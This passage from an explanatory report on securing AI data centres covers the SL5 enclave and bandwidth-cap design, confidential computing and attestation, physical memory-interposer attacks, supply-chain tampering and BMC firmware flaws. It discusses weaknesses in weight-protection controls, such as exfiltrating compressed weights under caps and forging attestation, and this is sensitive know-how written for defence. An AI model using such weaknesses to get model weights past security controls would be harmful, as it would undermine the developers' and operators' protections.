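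In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The separation between office systems and model systems apparently held, but it did not protect the ideas employees had shared in their messages. OpenAI told its employees and board at the time, but not the public.

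Logs can be a target too. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

Model weights can leak without a break-in when a customer already has a copy. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

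Most of these failures were ordinary, such as a missing second login factor or an old key. But the most skilled intruders are the least likely to be noticed, so we can't conclude from these cases that ordinary measures are enough against a state.

### Limiting what can leave

Thiergart and colleagues plan for every other control failing. Their SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains smaller networks called weight enclaves, which hold the systems that train, run or study the protected models directly. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, so researchers do that in the wider SL5 network.

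At the edge of each enclave, a hardware device caps the rate at which data can leave. Because the cap is in hardware, an intruder who controls the enclave's software cannot raise it. The time needed to copy a file out is

T = 8S/B

where T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes and B is the cap in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. For the 2-terabyte checkpoint at 1 megabit per second, T is 8 × 2,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000, or 16 million seconds, which is about 185 days.

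| Outbound cap | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed fourfold, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The last column matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, possibly with some loss of quality. At 1 megabit per second, the theft then takes about 46 days, well within the year that RAND assumes an SL4 attacker can spend on one operation. An operator who bases the cap on the size of the original file could therefore set it four times too high.

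These figures assume that the thief can use the whole link. If the thief can hide among legitimate traffic using only a tenth of the link's capacity, the theft would take 463 days instead of 46. The draft therefore adds a count of the data leaving the enclave and a search for data hidden in ordinary output. It does not set a figure for the cap, which would depend on the size of the model and the attacker the developer expects.

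In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. If they are not, the developer needs other controls. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out 125,000 bytes of text each second. If a chatbot sends each reader about 200 bytes a second, that is enough for some 600 people at once. This could suit an internal research team but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to fit more useful output under the cap, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before they leave the enclave.

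A cap also does little to protect small secrets, such as an encryption key or a page describing a new training method, because they would get through in a fraction of a second.

The SL5 draft would most burden companies that train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft has linked data centres with dedicated fibre to work on the same training run almost in real time. The draft would not allow this for protected models. Each enclave must be in a single facility, enclaves may not connect directly over a network, and any transfer over the cap must travel on encrypted drives.

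The corrections that sites exchange during training can be about as large as the weights themselves if they are not compressed. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange of 2 terabytes would take 185 days. A courier who delivered drives once a day would average 185 megabits per second, but current methods may exchange corrections every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily courier exchange as a speculative option for some kinds of training, and concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. The drives would also be an obvious target, since they are the approved way to move a whole model.

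### Encryption between sites

The wider SL5 network may still connect several facilities, and companies with less strict protection send model files between sites all the time. Long-distance cables cross land a company does not control, so it has to assume that someone can record the traffic. It can put a network encryptor at each end to scramble all outgoing data and unscramble incoming data.

The two ends of a connection first use public-key cryptography to prove their identities and agree on a secret key without sending it. They then encrypt the data with that key, using a faster method. An attacker who later breaks the public-key step can read recordings of old traffic.

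Thiergart and colleagues require every link between facilities to have at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Using two devices also makes a breakdown more likely, and an encryptor designed to fail safely cuts the link when it breaks down. The draft leaves open how to provide spares and whether any number of encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states.

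That doubt grew on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of public-key algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

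Two encryptors from different makers give no protection against a flaw in a public-key algorithm if both use that algorithm. The SL5 draft requires different suppliers but not algorithms based on different mathematics. Adding that requirement would be a simple change.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners and vendors of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they cannot update. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An earlier executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and seven other companies backed the faster move in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but gave no dates. The seven include Amazon,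 Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out much of the computing that AI developers use.

Otto linked the NSA's warning to research that Anthropic had published days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The joint statement of 5 December corrected this, saying the government had meant the undisclosed weaknesses, which are unrelated to that research. Anthropic said the lattice research does not break the two standards in practice but left the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run. A site that is replacing its algorithms now should therefore make sure it can replace them again.

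An AI site has to replace more than the quantum-vulnerable encryption on its long-distance links. The same kinds of algorithm sign administrators' logins, enclave software and BMC firmware updates, so an attacker who could forge signatures might not need to intercept anything. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The NSA also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Patients' medical records collected in 2026 would still be private when someone can read them, while model weights may be worth little by then because better models will exist.

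## Can data be protected from the people who run the machines?

Encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before processing it. At that point, whoever controls the machine can read it. A developer that rents servers therefore exposes its model weights to the cloud provider, and a customer who types a question exposes the question to both companies.

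Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma". Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarise patients' letters. The hospital worries that the developer or the cloud provider will read them. The developer worries that someone will copy the model's weights, and the cloud provider worries that the hospital's or the developer's software will attack its machines or its other tenants. Each could protect itself by taking full control of the server, but that would leave the other two worse off. A contract can settle who pays after a leak, but an administrator could still look at the data.

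Confidential computing uses hardware to process data in an area of the machine that the operator is not meant to be able to read.

### From start-up to decryption

The usual protected area is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one server can run many of them. The cloud provider manages them with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read their memory. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot obtain.

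The developer still needs evidence that the protection is on before it sends its weights. The process works roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key and some start-up code that other software cannot change. This is the hardware root of trust. The manufacturer also issues certificates with which outsiders can check the chip's signatures.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint. Engineers call this measured boot.
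3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and details of the chip and its firmware. The accelerator signs a report of its own. This is attestation.
4. A key server under the developer's control checks both signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
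5. Software in the protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators in AI data centres, publishes a reference design along these lines. The model arrives fully encrypted, and its developer keeps control of the weights even when the model runs on the customer's premises. The customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log.

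A fingerprint shows which software is running, but not what that software does. If the approved program copies every letter into a log, attestation will still confirm that the approved program is running. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to read the code, which the developer may want to keep secret. An outside auditor could inspect it and publish the approved fingerprint, but would have to repeat this after every update.

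### One request, there and back

Before sending a letter, the hospital's software checks the attestation reports itself. It then encrypts the letter so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The table shows what happens to the letter next, assuming everything works as designed and the approved software keeps no copies.

| Step | Where the text is readable | What the cloud provider can see | What the developer can see |
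|---|---|---|---|
| The request travels to the site | The hospital's computer | Sender's network address, time, approximate length | Nothing yet |
| The gateway chooses a server | Nowhere along this part of the route | The same, and which server gets the request | The customer's account, if the developer handles billing |
| The confidential virtual machine decrypts the request | Inside the protected area | How busy the server is, and some patterns of memory use | Only what the approved software reports, such as a word count |
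| The accelerator computes the answer | Inside the accelerator | Power draw, duration, volume of encrypted traffic | The same as in the previous step |
| The answer returns | The hospital's computer | Time and approximate length | Length, for billing |

The hospital never sees the weights. A site operator that only leases out the hall sees less than the cloud provider, mainly electricity use and perhaps traffic volume.

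Even patterns of memory use can reveal information. *TDXRay*, a notice from the processor maker AMD, describes a research tool that lets a server's operator trace which parts of memory an Intel-protected virtual machine uses. AMD considers such techniques outside the scope of its own protection.

A service can protect the hospital's letters without protecting the developer's weights, or the reverse, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats these as separate tasks. Confidential computing may even make the cloud provider's part of the dilemma harder, because the provider can no longer look inside a virtual machine for harmful code. The provider can still restrict the machine's network access or switch it off, so confidential computing does not protect availability.

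### Which chips support it, and what it costs

Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Arm has designed one too, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, tested it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel's older design, SGX, protects parts of programs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop it in favour of TDX, with post-quantum cryptography and better support for attached devices.

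NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell accelerators can join a protected virtual machine. But Thiergart and colleagues note in their SL5 draft that Blackwell relies on the processor's protection to isolate its memory and check its code. If the processor's protection fails, the accelerator's may fail too.

Confidential computing now slows trained models so little that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid using it to run them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured speed losses of 4 to 8 percent on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 accelerators. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput when running models and 10 to 13 percent in training, while badly configured ones lost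 30 to 40 percent.

The arithmetic runs as fast as before, and almost all the delay comes from communication. Each instruction to an accelerator has to travel through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the processor sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, and the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions cut the slowdown to 4 percent. Training is harder to speed up this way because the accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the weights, and the hardware has to encrypt all that traffic.

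Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which stands to benefit from low figures, although they write that NVIDIA has reported similar ones. They left out start-up, attestation and traffic between servers, so their training figure may not hold for a run across thousands of servers. If it did, a 10 to 13 percent loss at a site that costs $8.5 billion a year would amount to roughly $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion annually.

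### Neighbours on the same accelerator

A cloud provider may divide one accelerator among several customers to keep it busy. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small area of fast memory between programs, so one program could read data left behind by another. On one AMD card, this exposed about 181 megabytes for each question a user put to a chatbot, enough to reconstruct the answer. NVIDIA's chips did not have this flaw.

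Clearing the memory removes leftover data, but it does not help while two customers are using the hardware at the same time. *CloakLM* (2026) lists three places from which someone could try to copy the weights of a running model: another virtual machine on the same server, another accelerator on the same internal network, and the wiring between processor and accelerator. Common software makes this easier because it stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. The paper proposes scattering the weights around the memory, so that a thief who copies it gets them out of order. This could slow a thief down, but anyone who learns the arrangement can reassemble the weights.

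A neighbour could also alter data. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in nearby rows change. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which such attacks on GPUs sharply reduced a model's accuracy. In August 2026, The Hacker News reported that a new version, GPUThor, had defeated the error correction on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and gained control of the server. The A6000 is a workstation card and uses a different kind of memory from the B200, so the attack may not work at the largest AI sites.

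The simplest defence is to give each customer whole accelerators or whole servers, and to reset the hardware fully between customers. This leaves some expensive chips partly idle, which seems worthwhile for protecting frontier weights but may not be for a small company's chatbot.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have published at least four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. All four exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier memory protection for personal computers could cover only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel gave up some safeguards. The same data at the same memory location now always produces the same encrypted pattern, so an observer can learn to recognise it over time. The processor also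 can't check whether the data it reads is the latest version.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers exposed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited access to the motherboard, and control of the server's software | About $50 | Memory protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Direct access to the memory | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
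| TEE.fail (2025) | A few minutes at the server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | Intel: position unchanged. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Private memory of Intel TDX virtual machines, and forged attestation reports | The researchers notified both vendors before publishing |

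KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the device costs under 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. Earlier research had estimated the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated, and built their own equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

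TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also undermined the checks on accelerators. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could sign false reports about any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A chatbot interface then passed NVIDIA's checks while running with no protection.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, silently discarded some changes to a server's memory, so that the processor kept using old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on current DDR5 memory could only observe data, and those that altered data worked only on the older DDR4. On Intel machines, DDRop let the researchers read a victim's private memory and then restore everything, leaving no sign of tampering. They could also make a virtual machine with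 a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

The vendors do not dispute that such attacks work. Intel (2025) wrote of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with this kind of access, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It repeated this position a few weeks later in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fixes, for the same reason (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel recommends an optional mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Against DDRop, that mode would protect other customers' memory but would not stop the forged reports.

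Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption in current processors with a software update, so the underlying flaw will remain until operators replace the hardware.

### When the guarantee depends on the guards

Cloud providers offer confidential computing as a way to protect customers' data even from the providers themselves. But if the chip's manufacturer excludes physical attacks from the threats it defends against, customers still have to trust whoever controls the building, often the cloud provider or its landlord. Intel says customers should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

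Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, less than the five minutes ICD 705 allows guards to answer an alarm. A technician with a valid work order would not set off an alarm at all. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access as possible routes for an attack. The escorts and repair checks that protect drives and cables therefore have to cover memory modules too. A server normally has to be off while someone changes its memory, so an unexplained shutdown around the time of a visit deserves an inspection, though it would be easy to miss at a site where hardware fails every day.

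An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to sign false reports, without entering a guarded building. A customer that accepts any genuine chip might then send its data to the attacker's machine.

Customers can reduce this risk by accepting only chips that a named organisation has listed as its own. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, does this with a certificate tied to each processor's unique number. The check adds about 5 milliseconds and rejects keys stolen from unlisted processors. AMD and Intel have their own versions, but each works only on that company's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. None of these systems helps if someone tampers with a listed machine, a case Sakurai leaves to the organisation that owns the machine.

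Ordinary attestation has a related gap. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. An attacker could redirect such a connection to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affected systems including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

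Security guards can't stop attacks that need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which a malicious hypervisor could read and change the memory of AMD-protected virtual machines, or forge their attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from inside AMD processors to someone with administrator privileges. AMD gave SKYFALL the vulnerability number CVE-2026-40671. When a vendor fixes such a flaw, customers can set their key servers to refuse machines that still run the old firmware.

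Confidential computing is still worth using. Far more people can log in to a cloud provider's servers than can physically open one, and an attacker who needs both kinds of access has more chances to be caught. The technology protects the hospital from a curious administrator or a hacker who has broken into the hypervisor. It offers much less protection from a cloud provider that decides to cheat or that a government orders to cooperate, because the provider has both physical access and the administrator passwords.

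Better hardware could narrow this gap. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that resist physical tampering and isolate their own memory, so that a compromised processor cannot expose the weights. They warn that such features take years to develop and that developers must press vendors for them while a chip is still being designed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth.

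### RAND's highly secure inference data centre

RAND's 2026 proposal instead treats the building, network, software and circuits as one design, with physical access tightly restricted from the start. It covers SL5 sites that only run trained models, which RAND calls secure inference data centres.

The site's connections use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A simple one has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing to send a signal back. An intruder who gets a message in through a diode cannot use the same link to send anything out.

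A model must be able to send out its answers, so a diode alone cannot keep the weights in. The answers need a separate outgoing link with strict limits on traffic, such as the bandwidth caps in the SL5 draft. RAND also partitions the system so that breaking into one part does not give access to the rest.

For the most critical parts, RAND proposes formal verification. Engineers write a precise rule for what a component must not do, such as send data out of the partition that holds the weights except through an approved channel. They then prove mathematically that the design obeys the rule for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. Such proofs are much easier for small designs, so RAND wants components to have only the features they need. A proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, so it would not rule out a leak through radio signals if nobody had included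 them, or a backdoor that a factory added to the chip.

RAND accepts that these measures make the site unsuitable for most uses. Connectivity is limited, so a model could not freely search the web or work in a customer's online accounts. Fixed software suits formal verification, because a change may invalidate a proof, but it slows down repairing a flaw or installing a better model. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed designs and prototypes as the next step.

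## Can the equipment be trusted, and what do its vendors owe?

Even a chip with a proven design passes through factories, warehouses and trucks before it reaches the site. The operator makes almost none of the parts in an AI server. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, points out that a single server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware.

### From chip design to disposal

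A dishonest engineer could add a hidden function to a server chip's design, or the function could arrive in a circuit block that the designer bought from another company. Buyers have little chance of finding a few malicious circuits among billions. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask chip makers to vet their engineers and guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, because a backdoor in the chip would bypass every later protection.

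The chip factory could also alter the design, though it is far more likely to ship defective chips by accident. Guo and Tomlinson report that Google looks for faulty chips by screening hardware, running software checks and repeating some work on other machines. These methods find errors that occur in normal use, but they would miss a backdoor that waits for a secret trigger.

At the assembly plant, workers mount the chips on a circuit board with hundreds of other parts and load the firmware. Someone there could add a component, substitute a counterfeit or load altered code. The SL5 draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. It also requires an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. If the operator also tracks serial numbers, it can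 quickly find every rack that contains a suspect part, though the inventory alone cannot show which parts are suspect.

There is little public evidence of tampering at this stage. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to motherboards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly shown such a board.

Tampering in transit is better documented. An NSA document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describes agency staff intercepting parcels of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the parcels on. Tamper-evident seals and serial numbers may reveal such tampering, but a capable agency can copy a seal.

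When the server arrives, the operator can request attestation reports from its chips and compare them with the manufacturer's records. This may catch altered firmware or a swapped processor, but it will not catch an added part that leaves the firmware unchanged, such as the interposers in the memory attacks described earlier. The SL5 draft also has the operator test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that they block the host computer from accessing their memory, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware.

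Each later firmware update is another chance to change the machine. To guard against tampering, vendors usually sign updates digitally with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before installing them. This works only while the key stays secret. In 2024 the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models relied on a test key that the firmware maker AMI had labelled "DO NOT TRUST" and whose secret half had leaked.

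A server can also carry altered firmware from one customer to the next. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recounts how the company showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a rented server after the tenant left. A careful cloud provider therefore reinstalls and checks the firmware between tenants. When it disposes of a server, it has to erase keys and network settings from the circuit boards as well as data from the drives. Otherwise a dealer could pass that information on, or sell the used chips as new.

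### What a sample can miss

If a share p of the units has been altered and an inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of missing every altered unit is

(1 − p)^n

If 1 unit in 1,000 has been altered and 100 are inspected, the chance of finding no altered units is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. This calculation assumes a large delivery and an inspection that always recognises tampering.

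| Share of units altered | Chance of a miss, 100 inspected | 1,000 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Real inspections are less reliable than this. If an X-ray reveals the alteration only half the time, the chance of missing it rises from 90 to 95 percent. At half a day per server, 3,000 inspections would also take 1,500 working days.

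Sampling is much better at finding problems that affect many units than problems that affect only a few. If a supplier has slipped counterfeits into 5 percent of a delivery, a random sample of 100 units will miss them all less than 1 percent of the time. A spy, however, has good reason to alter only a few machines, preferably ones that will hold model weights. It therefore makes sense to inspect every server intended for the most sensitive work and to run automated checks, such as attestation, on all the others.

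### Genuine firmware with a serious flaw

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, partly because these attacks can bypass many ordinary security controls and persist even after the disk is replaced. Even unaltered, correctly signed firmware can contain mistakes that let an attacker in.

AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to many server makers. In late 2024, while studying AMI's fix for an earlier login flaw, Eclypsium found another that let an attacker take over the BMC across a network without a password. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the attacker could then install malware, damage the hardware or keep the server restarting indefinitely. The flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. Its severity score was 10 out of 10 where the BMC was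 open to the internet, and 9.6 where an attacker had to be on the same internal network. Isolating the management plane therefore barely lowers the score, but it greatly reduces how many people could attempt the attack.

AMI could not repair the servers itself, so it sent its fix to the server makers, which had to adapt it to each model before operators could install it. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw* (2025) reported on the early releases. The later dates come from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-54085*.

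| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI released its fix to server makers | 0 |
| 20 March | HPE released an update for the Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing | 9 |
| 17 April | Lenovo released its update | 37 |
| 25 June | The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 |

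These dates do not show when operators installed the updates, which required taking servers out of service. A developer renting a server could not write or install the fix. According to Eclypsium, this was the first BMC flaw that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The CISA (2025) notice cites evidence of active exploitation but names no attackers or victims.

Dell was unaffected because it uses its own BMC firmware, but changing brands is not a general solution. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that HD Moore, founder of the security firm runZero, has since found new BMC flaws in products from several makers, including Dell. Moore's scans found more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, and 54 percent of them had at least one critical vulnerability. As many as 75,000 still had a weakness catalogued in 2013.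 Inside company networks, nearly 29 percent of 126,761 BMCs had a critical vulnerability. The scans covered servers in general, so they do not show how well AI sites maintain theirs.

### More flaws, and a slow route to repair

Companies are now finding software flaws much faster, largely with AI. In mid-2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 vulnerabilities to be recorded that year, 46 percent more than it originally forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

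Attacks have not risen at the same rate. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 percent of those published, so operators can leave most new flaws for routine maintenance. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Operators have less time to spare with firmware, because waiting 37 days for a server maker, as Lenovo's customers did, would use up nearly half of the 80.

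A flaw in EDK II shows the same delay. EDK II is open-source code that most server makers use for UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer. A programming mistake from 2008 let an attacker interfere with a server while it loaded its operating system over the network, a common way to set up many machines at once. Google's AI tools found the mistake in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). An attacker on the network could reliably stop the server from starting. To run malicious code on it, the attacker would need to know the exact firmware version, but at a site with thousands of identical servers, that knowledge would apply to all of them.

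The finders had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 so that vendors could prepare. But AMI publicly posted a description and a proposed fix in September 2026, according to an Ars Technica article by Dan Goodin quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). The project adopted the fix on 15 October, and HPE's repaired firmware is dated 11 to 13 November. Anthropic expects the remaining updates to take months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). ThreatRoundup had found no reports of attacks by 2 December.

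Some vendors take months just to state whether a flaw affects them. The US coordination centre CERT/CC notified AMI and Cisco of a different UEFI flaw on 8 April 2026. AMI replied the next day, but Cisco's statement is dated 7 September, according to CERT/CC's record by Sarvepalli (2026).

### Few chip makers, and many parts from China

Because so many sites rely on NVIDIA's accelerators, a flaw in them could affect much of the industry at once. Buying from AMD or Google as well reduces that risk, but does little to reduce dependence on one manufacturer, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced accelerators for all three. Operators who add a second kind of chip must also adapt their software and maintain another set of firmware. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers only where feasible, and for other safeguards where the market offers too few suppliers.

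For other equipment, much of the concern is about China. Chinese companies make many of the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light for a site's fibre cables. They also make most of the world's lithium-ion cells, which many sites use for backup power. Chinese factories supply transformers, generators and some cooling parts as well.

IAPS argues that this dependence gives China a chance to tamper with equipment before delivery and a chokepoint it could use in a crisis. IAPS wants governments to map which components come from China and then move their production to more trusted countries. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI predicted that China would delay replacement parts for damaged sites if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Gladstone also described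 a $20,000 attack that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

The main objections to moving supply are cost and delay. New factories take years to build, and electrical equipment is already scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* treats these shortages as a possible limit on the power the US grid can supply to AI by 2030. A finished one-gigawatt site left idle for a month by the wait for a non-Chinese part could lose about $700 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of annual costs.

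Moving final assembly may also change little if the electronics inside still come from China. IAPS accepts that products made elsewhere can be tampered with too. It would be more practical to start with parts that contain software and can disrupt many machines, such as power controllers and network equipment. A plain transformer has no code to alter, so the danger is having no replacement when one fails, and storing spares would fix that sooner than building a new factory.

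### What vendors must do by law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. It covers servers, network switches and separately sold firmware. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check the components they buy and keep a list of the software in each product. They must fix flaws "without delay" and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. In a case like MegaRAC, both the firmware company and the server maker would have duties.

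The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking the central requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

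The act leaves gaps for AI data centres. Servers sold before December 2027 are subject to the reporting duties, but their makers do not have to meet the other requirements unless someone substantially modifies the product later. The act will therefore never require makers to fix flaws in many of the servers that companies are installing now. Where makers do have to fix flaws "without delay", the act sets no number of days. The reporting deadlines start only when the manufacturer learns of exploitation, so the MegaRAC flaw would probably not have required a report in March 2025, when nobody knew of an attack. The act also probably does not cover a cloud provider that designs accelerators for its own use and does not sell them.

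US restrictions focus on who made the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that the government considers a threat to national security, including products from Huawei and ZTE. New models of listed equipment cannot get the FCC approval they need for sale in the United States. In October 2025, the commission voted to extend this ban to devices that contain certain components from listed companies. It later added whole classes of foreign-made products to the list: drones in December 2025 and consumer routers in March 2026. Owners can generally keep using equipment that the FCC approved earlier. The list does not cover ordinary transformers or cooling pumps.

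The Commerce Department has broader powers. Under its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), it can block or set conditions on transactions involving companies tied to China, Russia and other countries it classes as foreign adversaries. It used them to ban sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024 and to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in 2025. IAPS proposes an ICTS rule for AI data centre components. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the department had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centres.

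Neither US programme requires makers to fix flaws, so a server from an approved company can still arrive with vulnerable firmware. CISA's deadline in the MegaRAC case applied to federal agencies that used the equipment, not to the companies that made it.

### Recovering the cost from a vendor

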